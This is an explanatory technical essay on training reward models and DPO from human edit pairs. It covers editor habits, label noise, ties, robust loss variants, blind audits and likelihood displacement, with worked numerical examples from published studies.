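Editors may fix fewer errors when a draft is more fluent. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate a newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for varied, natural French. Six students edited each version. Those who received the more idiomatic version seemed to make fewer edits, miss more errors and make fewer successful repairs. The study covered only twelve students and one editorial, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds more widely, edits to better-sounding responses will contain fewer repairs, even where the responses still have faults.

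### When editors ignored the feedback

Paid editors of chatbot responses also follow their own preferences. Wang and colleagues report that many of the early HelpSteer3 editors disagreed with the feedback other annotators had written for them and instead made the changes they thought were needed. The team inspected a sample of these disagreements and found that the feedback was right much more often than the editors. The researchers suspect that effort was the reason, since an editor who accepts that a response has a serious fault has to fix it, while a feedback writer only has to point it out.

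Editors later reworked these tasks, which left 3,274 originals with both a "bad" edit that ignored the feedback and a "good" edit that followed it. The originals averaged about 1,700 characters. Bad edits shortened them by an average of 122 characters, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues think the bad edits were shorter because deleting text is easier than writing it. Nobody compared the bad edits with the originals, so some may have been improvements even though they ignored the feedback.

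After supervised fine-tuning on the project's human edits, NVIDIA's editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original wording, so a model can predict most of a revision by copying. Wang and colleagues suggest that the editing model learned to do this.

To correct this, they trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss to score each good edit above both the bad edit and an unchanged copy of the original. Putting each original's two pairs in the same training step gave slightly higher accuracy on held-out pairs than separating them. Reinforcement learning with this reward model then stopped the copying.

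Reinforcement learning also made the edited responses longer. On MT Bench, a set of test conversations, their average length rose from 2,284 to 2,614 characters. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the model no longer copying responses unchanged, but that can explain only a small part of it. The unedited responses averaged 2,200 characters, so the editing model was adding 84 on average before reinforcement learning. If it left 30% of the responses unchanged, it added an average of about 120 characters to the others. Adding that many to every response would have raised the average length to about 2,320. The remaining growth of nearly 300 characters means that the model also began adding more text when it edited. The reward model may have encouraged this, since the good edits in its training data were on average 155 characters longer than the bad ones.

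Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the editing model on the same human edits but without the feedback. On Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult prompts, responses edited by this version scored 84.5, compared with 85.0 for the unedited responses. The margins of error are about 1.5 points either way, so this doesn't show that editing made the responses worse, but there is no sign that it helped. A version trained with feedback, also without reinforcement learning, scored 86.4. But on the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, editing without feedback raised the score from 57.6 to 67.4, more than editing with feedback did.

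Both cases used the same human edits, which editors had made in response to feedback. The weaker model lacked any statement of what had been wrong. It still learned changes that did well on easy questions but had no measurable benefit on hard ones. Edit pairs also lack this information, because their labels record that the revision is better but not why.

### What a cosmetic pair teaches

If two responses are equally good, independent readers should choose each about half the time. Their choices cancel out, and a reward model learns to score the two equally. The label on an edit pair always favors the revision, so if editors keep making the same cosmetic change, no opposing labels offset it, and the model learns to score responses with that change higher.

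A reward model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the model gives a response $w$ extra points for using "hard" instead of "difficult", and that "hard" is the chosen word in a share $p$ of the pairs where the two words differ. The average loss is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(w) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-w)$$

which is lowest when

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best weight is zero when $p$ is 0.5 and 2.2 points when $p$ is 0.9. If every editor changes "difficult" to "hard" and nobody does the reverse, $p$ is 1 and no weight is large enough. The weight $w$ then keeps growing until training stops, and the model ends up treating a matter of taste as a large difference in quality.

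The formula also explains why some cosmetic edits are harmless. If half the editors prefer "hard" and the other half prefer "difficult", the labels cancel just as readers' choices would. Cosmetic edits cause problems when editors share a habit, or when a few people edit much more than the rest. In the financial text that Bodart and colleagues used, the number of clearly unnecessary edits ranged from 1 to 25 per student.

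A model may even learn editors' habits more easily than their repairs, because a favorite word or a preferred length can appear in thousands of pairs on every subject. Correcting the year of the Everest ascent teaches the model something about Everest, but the next repair may be about tax law or a French verb.

The easiest editing habit to measure is changing a response's length. In HelpSteer3, editors lengthened code responses by an average of 782 characters, with a standard deviation of 1,191. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about 74% of the revisions were longer than their originals, and a reward model trained on those pairs could get that share of the labels right by always choosing the longer text. For general questions, the average increase was 34 characters with a standard deviation of 758, so the same rule would be right only about 52% of the time. The real changes probably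 don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the difference between code and general questions is large enough to show up even in a rough estimate.

Part of the extra length reflects a house style, because the project's guidelines encouraged feedback on whether the code had enough comments. Longer code can be better, but an experienced programmer might delete all the line-by-line comments that a beginner might welcome.

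### Tying edits to stated faults

The most direct remedy is to allow edits only where someone has already described a fault. HelpSteer3's final procedure comes close to this, and excluding responses rated perfectly helpful serves the same purpose.

Editors who describe the faults they fix may invent some to justify their changes. The LAMP writers named a fault for every change they made, yet they edited even paragraphs they had given the top score. Feedback writers who don't make the edits have less reason to invent faults, though they can still object to matters of taste.

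Checking that the editor acted on the feedback is harder. In HelpSteer3, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the editor's summary of the changes addressed each piece of feedback, and the team removed unaddressed feedback from the training examples. Because this check uses the editor's summary rather than the edit itself, it would miss an editor who claimed to have corrected the year but hadn't, or one who corrected it and then rewrote three other sentences for no reason.

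### Dropping small changes

A developer could instead discard pairs with nearly identical texts, as Meta did with similar responses for Llama 3. But that would also remove small corrections, such as the changed year in the Everest answer.

In a more serious example from the Finnish edits, the BBC's text promised to publish contributors' names "unless you ask us not to", but the machine translation amounted to "except if you ask us to be". One student restored the meaning mainly by adding one Finnish word meaning "without publishing". Another made a similarly small change but left the clause ungrammatical, so edit distance could not be used to distinguish the successful correction from the failed one.

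A large edit is no more certain to be an improvement than a small one. Moving a word within a sentence can add more to the edit distance than correcting the word, but Koponen and Salmi judged 80% of word-order changes unnecessary. *PREDICT* also found, using simulated users, that edit distance is at best a rough guide to what people want.

Filtering by the type of edit works better if someone has checked how often each type is necessary in similar data. In Koponen and Salmi's study, 84% of insertions were necessary, compared with about 30% of deletions. But these shares vary with the system. In the larger study, 51% of deletions from the neural translation were correct and necessary, compared with 20% from the rule-based one. A filter that dropped all deletions would have removed many necessary corrections from the neural system's pairs.

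### Recording ties

If a reader can't say which version is better, the pair can go into training as a tie. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means counting half a vote for each text. With $d$ for the revision's lead in points, the loss becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when either text leads by two points. Training on a tie therefore pushes the scores together, while dropping the pair leaves them unchanged. This makes ties useful for undoing a habit. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in that the revision says "hard" instead of "difficult", and readers prefer "hard" in 10 and call the other 90 ties. Each tie counts as half a vote, so $p$ is 0.55 and the best weight for "hard" is only 0.2 points.

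Ties may be common even after a lot of editing. Wang and colleagues had in-house annotators compare a model's ordinary responses with the output of the full feedback-and-edit system. The annotators rated the system's response better in 16 of 44 valid comparisons, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. The system worked from several new drafts and picked the best result, so these are not edit pairs. Still, always marking the system's response as chosen would have been justified in only 16 of the 44 comparisons.

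The drawback is that somebody has to read both versions, which edit pairs were meant to make unnecessary. The raters in the French study also disagreed most about whether a revision was slightly better or no better. But when one rater sees an improvement and the other sees none, the revision can count for three-quarters of a vote instead of a whole one.

### Asking for a smaller margin

Recording ties separates edits that matter from edits that don't, but ordinary DPO still treats a small improvement like a large one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add a term for the size of the difference:

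$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta\big)$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the score that a response has in the ordinary DPO loss, and the offset $\Delta$ is the lead that the chosen response should have. It grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores:

$$\Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_w) - \text{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

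The function $f$ increases with the difference, and $\alpha$ sets how much the offset matters. With $\alpha$ at zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

Suppose a developer sets the offset to 2 for the corrected year and to 0 for the change from "difficult" to "hard". If the revision leads by one point in both pairs, the loss is 1.31 for the year and 0.31 for the word. Training therefore gives more weight to the year, because its revision does not yet lead by the required two points.

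But a cosmetic pair with a zero offset still pushes the model toward the revision. At the start of training, when both texts have a score of zero, the strength of that push is $\sigma(\Delta)$. This is 0.88 for the repaired year and 0.5 for the cosmetic word change, so the cosmetic edit gets more than half the push of the repair. It is better to record pairs with no real difference as ties or leave them out, and to use offsets only to rank genuine improvements by size.

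Amini and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews, toxic language and summaries, but none of the experiments used edit pairs. When they used 5,000 pairs to train a small model to write positive reviews, training with an offset produced all the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and drift from the starting model. For summaries, they set the offsets from people's quality ratings, and the resulting summaries beat human-written ones more often, on average, than summaries from ordinary DPO did.

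Edit pairs also lack the quality scores the method needs. Using edit distance instead would be convenient but would require a larger lead for a cosmetic rewrite than for the corrected year. Amini and colleagues suggest asking people how much better one response is. For edit pairs, the editor could grade each revision before submitting it. But editors tend to think well of their own work, so a second reader would have to check at least a sample of the grades.

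## Disagreement between annotators and the label noise it leaves

If a second reader prefers the original to the revision, the editor may have made a mistake. An editor who accidentally types 1935 instead of 1953 as the year Everest was first climbed has made the answer worse, and would readily agree. The label marking that revision as better is wrong, and the developer should reverse it or drop the pair.

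The editor and the reader may also have different standards. A caption writer will cut the sentence about John Hunt's expedition, while a schoolbook writer will keep it, so the developer has to decide whose standard the model should follow or state the purpose in the prompt.

Readers can disagree about which version is better even when they have the same purpose. Among people who ask when Everest was first climbed, some want only the date and others like a little background. No label is right for all of them, and the most a model can learn is how many people prefer each version. More data can measure that split, but *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this kind of uncertainty is inherent in human preferences and that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve it.

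### How edit pairs hide a division

Suppose only some of the model's drafts include a sentence about the expedition. The caption editor cuts the sentence from a draft that has it, and the schoolbook editor adds it to a draft that doesn't. The label on the first edit pair favors the short answer, and the label on the second favors the long one. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both would learn that the sentence makes no difference on average, which is a fair summary of what the editors want.

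Now suppose that every draft mentions the expedition, because the model always adds background. Of 100 editors, 50 cut the sentence and 50 are happy with it. Each cut produces a pair that favors the shorter answer. The satisfied editors produce either no pairs or pairs in which both texts keep the sentence. The labels therefore favor cutting by 50 to 0, even though the editors were evenly split. This split is even harder to see with only one editor, because there are no other editors' choices to compare.

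Label noise can remain even when several editors revise the same original. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had four accounting experts each edit the same 200 answers by Claude 3 Sonnet, with access to the same reference answers. If the edits were used as preference pairs, all 800 revisions would count as better than their originals, even where one expert shortened an answer and another lengthened it. Devatine and Abraham used the revisions to predict editing time, but data like theirs would also suit a study of how far editors agree.

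*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used overlap between editors to measure how serious a fault is. Three professional translators edited each machine translation. A passage that two of them changed counted as a minor error, and one that all three changed as a major error. A developer could similarly ignore changes to passages that only one of three editors touched. That would triple the cost of editing, and editors who share a habit would still confirm each other's changes. It would also discard many edits when editors are free to change what they like. Chakrabarty and colleagues urged LAMP's writers to improve the text as they saw fit, and the writers only partly agreed even on which passages to mark.

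Editors' training affects what they change. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how two groups revised the same 24 French machine translations of research abstracts on language technology. One group were experts in that field, whom the researchers encouraged to edit their own abstracts. The other group were translators and linguists.

| | Field experts | Translators and linguists |
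|---|---|---|
| Quality after editing, out of 100 (61.7 before) | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| Errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Errors changed but not corrected | 30 | 33 |
| Errors left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct passages changed, still correct | 99 | 49 |
| Correct passages made worse | 33 | 26 |

The experts and the translators both improved the translations, but their edits would supply different training data. The experts corrected more errors but rewrote far more passages that were already correct. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have followed the professional convention of making only necessary changes, or may have lacked the knowledge to spot wrong technical terms. An edit log can't separate these explanations, because tolerated errors and missed errors look the same in it. About 8% of each group's changes damaged correct text. There were only four translators, so their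 figures may reflect individual habits as much as training.

### What readers disagree about

Disagreement can be measured when several people judge the same pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two such datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response for helpfulness, and the researchers treated the difference between the ratings as a preference. Judges favored different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one judge who significantly preferred it.

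The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
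| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| The limits of what a model can do | 4% | 4% |

Errors account for a minority of the disagreements, and even those may not come from a judge's mistake, since two people can notice the same error and differ over how much it matters. The percentages are approximate because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately about them. Still, the percentages would have to be badly wrong to support the usual assumption that a dissenting judge has made a mistake.

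Editors also change length, the most common cause of disagreement, in a consistent direction, as HelpSteer3's editors did when they lengthened code responses. *Oversight in Action* (2024) describes an instructor who reviewed a language model's draft answers in a discussion forum. The instructor adopted 95 of the drafts and mainly cut text from most of those that needed editing. Students may well have preferred the shorter answers, but the edits alone cannot establish that. A reward model trained on the instructor's edit pairs would learn to favor brevity, the opposite of what it would learn from HelpSteer3's code edits.

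Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when judges disagree about which is better. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, separated the responses almost as widely when judges disagreed as when they agreed. The gap was 1.57 points when judges agreed on a winner, 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 1.34 points for pairs in which each response had strong supporters.

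A further test tried to identify the pairs annotators disagreed on from the gap between a model's scores for the two responses, on the assumption that disagreement makes the gap smaller. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 for MultiPref and 0.48 for HelpSteer2. Training on every individual judgement gave 0.44 and 0.49, so keeping the dissenting votes didn't help.

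Part of the difficulty is that a single score for each response can't show how much readers disagree. The correct difference between two responses' scores is zero both when every reader is indifferent and when half strongly prefer one response and half the other. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where people differ. One of these models scored 0.62 and 0.58 at finding pairs that divided readers, and it predicted which response a judge would choose as accurately as the ordinary models did. However, it learned from several judgements of each pair, and an edit pair usually comes with only one.

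### Agreement produced by filtering

Comparison datasets can also hide disagreement. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* graded each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no grade of 0. The compilers kept only the three closest grades for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important.

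Suppose five people grade a pair −2, −2, 2, 2 and 2. The three closest grades are identical, so the dataset records a unanimous judgement that the second response is better and omits the two grades that favoured the first. If three people grade the pair −2, 1 and 2, it is left out of the dataset. Omitting the opposing grades and leaving out the pair both raise the measured agreement.

After this filtering, agreement was 0.89 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset built with similar filters, reached 0.88. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.39 when they restored all the judgements in HelpSteer2. They derived preferences from separate ratings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but filtering probably accounts for much of the difference. Removing contested pairs is a reasonable way to build a training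 set with a clear signal, but it means the 0.89 measures agreement only on the pairs that were kept, not how much annotators agree in general.

The grades also varied with the company that managed the annotators. Annotators at one company mostly expressed strong preferences, while those at another, who handled the multilingual pairs, more often called a response slightly better. The compilers suspect that the companies train people differently, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses. Editors hired through a company could likewise apply that company's own standard.

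### Random flips and shared habits

The usual mathematical treatment of label noise ignores these causes and assumes that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. If a share $p$ of readers truly prefers a response, the share of labels in its favor is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If the true preference for a response is 80% and 20% of labels are flipped, the share of labels that favor it is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 68%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the response's lead in score is the logarithm of its odds of being preferred, so the lead falls from $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points to $\log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$.

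Random label flips make real differences look smaller, but they don't change which response is ahead unless they affect more than half the labels. They also can't create a preference where none exists, because a true preference rate of 50% remains 50% at any flip rate.

A shared editing habit can create a bias in the preference data. If 40% of a developer's edit pairs are cosmetic and all of them change "difficult" to "hard", training rewards "hard" even though readers don't care which word appears. Adding more pairs of the same kind only makes the evidence for "hard" look stronger.

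A cosmetic share of 40% is plausible. In *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of machine translation involving Sinhala, GPT-5.2 classified 49.5% of translators' edits to literary texts as purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked a sample of the classifications and agreed well with one another. Some of those stylistic edits were probably real improvements. No single type of stylistic edit dominated, so their effects on training may partly cancel. The risk depends on both how many cosmetic edits there are and how many of them favor the same kind of change.

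### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Two modified versions of DPO are meant for noisy labels. To write them compactly, let $m$ be the chosen response's current lead, the expression inside the outer brackets of the DPO loss. The ordinary loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and the loss with the label reversed would be $-\log\sigma(-m)$. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, mixes the two:

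$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

With label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each label counts as four-fifths of a vote for the chosen response and one-fifth for the rejected one. The loss rises if the chosen response's lead grows beyond $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points, which keeps the model from becoming extremely confident. But smoothing also shrinks leads that randomly flipped labels have already shrunk.

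Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead subtract the reversed loss and rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose 100 pairs all deserve the same label, but 20 of the labels have been flipped at random. In the corrected loss, the 80 correct pairs add 106.7 votes for the right response and subtract 26.7 from the wrong one. The 20 flipped pairs add 26.7 votes for the wrong response and subtract 6.7 from the right one. The total is 100 votes for the right response and none for the wrong one, the same as if no labels had been flipped.

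The correction requires more data. For a simplified kind of language model, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on the error that grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs for the same guarantee as with clean labels. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the corrected loss with a plus sign instead of a minus and without the division, which turns it into label smoothing.

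The cancellation works only because the data contains flipped pairs that offset the subtracted term. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, if 100 pairs share an editing habit and all have the same label, the corrected loss assigns a total weight of 133 in favor of the habit and −33 against it. The table gives the lead at which each loss is lowest for the same $\varepsilon$.

| Situation | Lead readers would give | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
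|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% preference, 20% random flips | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| Cosmetic habit, favored by 75% of labels | 0 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 2.40 |
| Cosmetic habit, favored by all labels | 0 | No limit | 1.39 | No limit |

The corrected loss recovers the exact true lead when flips are random, but it also more than doubles the reward for a habit that 75% of the labels favor. The smoothed loss limits the reward for the habit and for real repairs equally. Both losses apply the same $\varepsilon$ to every pair, so they treat the corrected year and the changed word the same way.

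The strength of each training step follows the same pattern. When training starts, ordinary DPO pushes the model toward the chosen response with a strength of 0.5. Smoothing lowers this to 0.3, and the correction raises it to 0.83. As the chosen response's lead grows, the ordinary push falls toward zero, but the corrected push never falls below 0.33. This remaining push is harmless if pairs with opposing labels offset it, but they seldom do when the revision is always the chosen text.

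The flip rate is hard to know. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5% to 20% covers most human annotation, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise of 20% to 40%, counting ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out data are also edit pairs, they contain the same habits, and the value that best reproduces those habits will score highest. If Misra and colleagues' balance equation held, the Bradley–Terry model would already account for edits in the wrong direction, so correcting for them would overstate every difference in score between responses.

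### Noise that depends on the text

Newer methods drop the assumption that all labels are equally reliable. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair and train on

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big)$$

The method predicts the flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the difference between the scores it gives them. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the flip estimates. A pair with a flip probability of 0.5 has no effect on the language model, and a pair above 0.5 pushes it toward the rejected response.

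The researchers reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using a simulated rule to choose which ones. A small model trained with their method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the best alternative and 51.9% for DPO. Without the added reversals, it still ranked pairs better than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its responses won about as often as DPO's. The simulated rule had the same mathematical form as the method's estimate, which probably made the reversals easier to find than real labeling errors.

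The method would have trouble with edit pairs for two reasons. First, its measurements are the same whichever response is marked chosen, so it can learn that labels are less reliable when the lengths differ a lot, but not that they are unreliable only when the longer response is marked chosen. Second, it needs some labels to conflict with the model's predictions. If every label favors "hard", the model soon predicts the labels perfectly, and the best-fitting flip probability is close to zero.

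Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each label as possibly clean, flipped or a tie, and a tie resembles a cosmetic edit. A current lead far above the recent average counts as evidence that a pair's label is right, one far below it suggests a flip, and one near it suggests a tie. Training then mixes the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a loss that discourages a large lead either way.

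Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, responses from this method beat DPO's 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. When the researchers replaced 30% of the training pairs with responses of equal quality, the win rate was 68.5%, compared with 51.6% for *RE-PO*, another method that weights labels by reliability. In MultiPref, the average weight the method placed on a tie rose only slightly with real disagreement, from 0.081 when judges were unanimous to 0.090 when they diverged, and was 0.100 when most of them called a tie.

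This approach could make things worse for pairs that share a habit. Training begins with ordinary DPO, which can teach the model to prefer "hard". The pairs with that change then have above-average leads, so the method treats them as clean. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the lead may be misleading when the model and its frozen starting version share systematic errors.

*PORT* (2026) sorts robust methods into smoothing, filtering and reweighting. Of the methods it lists, Filtered DPO uses information besides the labels. It discards pairs whose scores from a separately trained reward model are too close. This could remove edits that are only cosmetic, if the reward model had not learned to favor the same cosmetic changes. But a reward model that favors long answers would lead the filter to keep edits just because they added text.

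### A blind audit

A developer can most directly estimate how many labels readers would agree with by drawing 200 edit pairs at random and showing each to a reader who has not seen it before. The two versions should be in random order, with no hint of which is the revision, and the readers should resemble the people the model will serve. A language model is a poor substitute for these readers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, a model judge declared a winner about as often when people were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

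Suppose readers choose the revision in 150 of the 200 pairs. The estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

or about 69% to 81%. To halve the width of that interval, the developer would need four times as many pairs.

Readers also make mistakes. If they pick the wrong version 10% of the time, the formula for random flips can be run backwards:

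$$p = \frac{0.75 - 0.10}{1 - 2 \times 0.10} = 0.81$$

The interval becomes 74% to 89%. The assumption of random flips is more reasonable here than for the edits themselves, because readers don't know which version is the revision. It fails if they can recognize edited text or share the editors' habits, as the judges of LAMP's paragraphs may have done.

A developer can estimate the error rate by showing readers some pairs twice. If readers err 10% of the time, independently on each showing, they will contradict themselves on 18% of the repeats. But readers may also contradict themselves because the two versions are equally good, so it helps to include some pairs with a known answer. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, to check how thoroughly their translators worked. In the Everest example, a pair with a known answer could have the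 right year in one version and a wrong year in the other.

One reader per pair is enough to estimate how often readers prefer the revision overall, but not to tell wrong labels from divided readers. A result of 75% across 200 pairs could mean that everyone prefers the revision in 150 pairs and the original in the other 50, or that readers split three to one in favor of the revision on every pair. With two readers per pair and no reading errors, the two would always agree in the first case but only 62.5% of the time in the second. If they always agree, the developer can look for the 50 bad pairs and remove them. If readers split three to one on every pair, there are no bad pairs to remove, and each pair should be labeled as a 75% preference for the revision.

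An overall figure can also hide differences between types of edit. Suppose 80 of 200 pairs are cosmetic edits, and readers choose the revision in 40 of those and in 110 of the other 120. They prefer the revision in 75% of all pairs but in only half of the cosmetic ones. The developer should therefore sort the pairs by type of edit before looking at the readers' answers, then calculate the share for each type. The 95% interval for the cosmetic pairs runs from 39% to 61%, which is wide but rules out a strong preference.

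These shares can serve as $\varepsilon$ for label smoothing, with a different value for each type of edit. For the cosmetic pairs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which weights both versions equally and removes the reward for the habit. For the other pairs, it is 10 out of 120, or 0.08, and the revision can still lead by 2.4 points.

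## What training does with two nearly identical texts

DPO could make a model worse even if readers agreed with every label in a set of edit pairs. Its loss depends only on how much training changes the revision's probability relative to the original's, and the two texts share most of their words.

### Which tokens make up the lead

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the chosen response's lead in the DPO loss splits into one term per token. Let $d_i(y)$ be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of token $i$:

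$$d_i(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The lead is then

$$m = \beta\left(\sum_i d_i(y_w) - \sum_i d_i(y_l)\right)$$

Suppose a response about Everest is 200 tokens long and the editor changes only token 120, from "1954" to "1953". (Real models may split a year into several tokens.) The table gives invented values for the sums partway through training.

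| Tokens | Change for the revision | Change for the original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–119, before the edit | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 120, the year | +0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| 121–200, after the edit | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| Whole text | −0.7 | −3.3 | 2.6 |

The first 119 tokens are the same in both texts and follow the same words, so their terms cancel. The texts differ only in the year, which the edit corrected. The last 80 tokens are also the same, but they follow "1953" in one text and "1954" in the other. The model can give them different probabilities in the two contexts, so their terms don't cancel. In this example, they contribute almost as much to the lead as the year does.

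With $\beta$ at 0.1, the lead is 0.26 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.57, but the revision's log-probability has changed by −0.7, which makes it only half as probable as before. Most of that drop is in the opening 119 tokens, which both texts share. Training on other pairs can make those tokens less probable without changing the loss on this pair.

The tokens after the edit can also lose probability because of the pair itself. At each position the model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training a model to make a token more probable pushes its raw score up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. DPO does this in the revision and pushes the same token down in the original. If the model represents the two contexts so similarly that both pushes act on the same score, the net push is proportional to

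$$(1-p_w) - (1-p_l) = p_l - p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the token's probability after the revised text and $p_l$ its probability after the original text. If a word has a probability of 0.9 after "1953" and 0.8 after "1954", the net push is −0.1. Training makes a perfectly good word less likely because it fits the corrected text better. If it fits the original better, training makes it more likely. Each push is small, but there are 80 such tokens.

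Deletions have a more obvious side effect. When an editor cuts the sentence about John Hunt's expedition, that sentence appears only in the rejected text, so DPO pushes the model away from a true statement. Nothing in the data shows that the editor only wanted a shorter answer.

### How the chosen text can lose probability

Pal and colleagues drew attention to the problem in their 2024 work on a model called Smaug. They attributed it to pairs with a small edit distance and proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen text becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. The penalty would apply to the revision in the table, whose probability has halved. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPO-Positive still has DPO's underlying problem.

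In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this loss of probability "likelihood displacement" and reproduce it with single-token answers. They gave three small models statements to agree or disagree with, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lowercase "yes" gained.

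A simplified example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The three answers lie on a scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2, and training can only shift the model along this scale. Favoring "No" over "Never" requires a shift in the positive direction, which helps "Yes" most. If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, a shift of one unit changes them to 30%, under 1% and 70%. The DPO loss has fallen, because "No" is now 46 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now usually answers "Yes", the opposite of what the training was meant to teach.

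A real model represents each token by a long list of numbers, and training on one pair pushes the model in the direction of the difference between the two tokens' lists. When the tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and what remains may point toward a token that nobody wanted. The same applies to the first changed token of an edit pair, because training compares two tokens that follow identical text. For example, training the model to prefer 1953 to 1954 might make 1952 more likely.

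For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each position. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these lists over the chosen and rejected texts, their score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Identical texts score zero, and a higher score predicts that the chosen text will lose more probability. Suppose an editor only cuts a passage, so that $H_l$ is roughly $H_w$ plus the embeddings of the deleted words. If those embeddings point in broadly the same direction as the rest, the score is above zero, whereas adding such a passage would put it below zero. Cuts are therefore riskier than additions on this measure, but Razin and colleagues used ordinary preference data and did not test this on edits.

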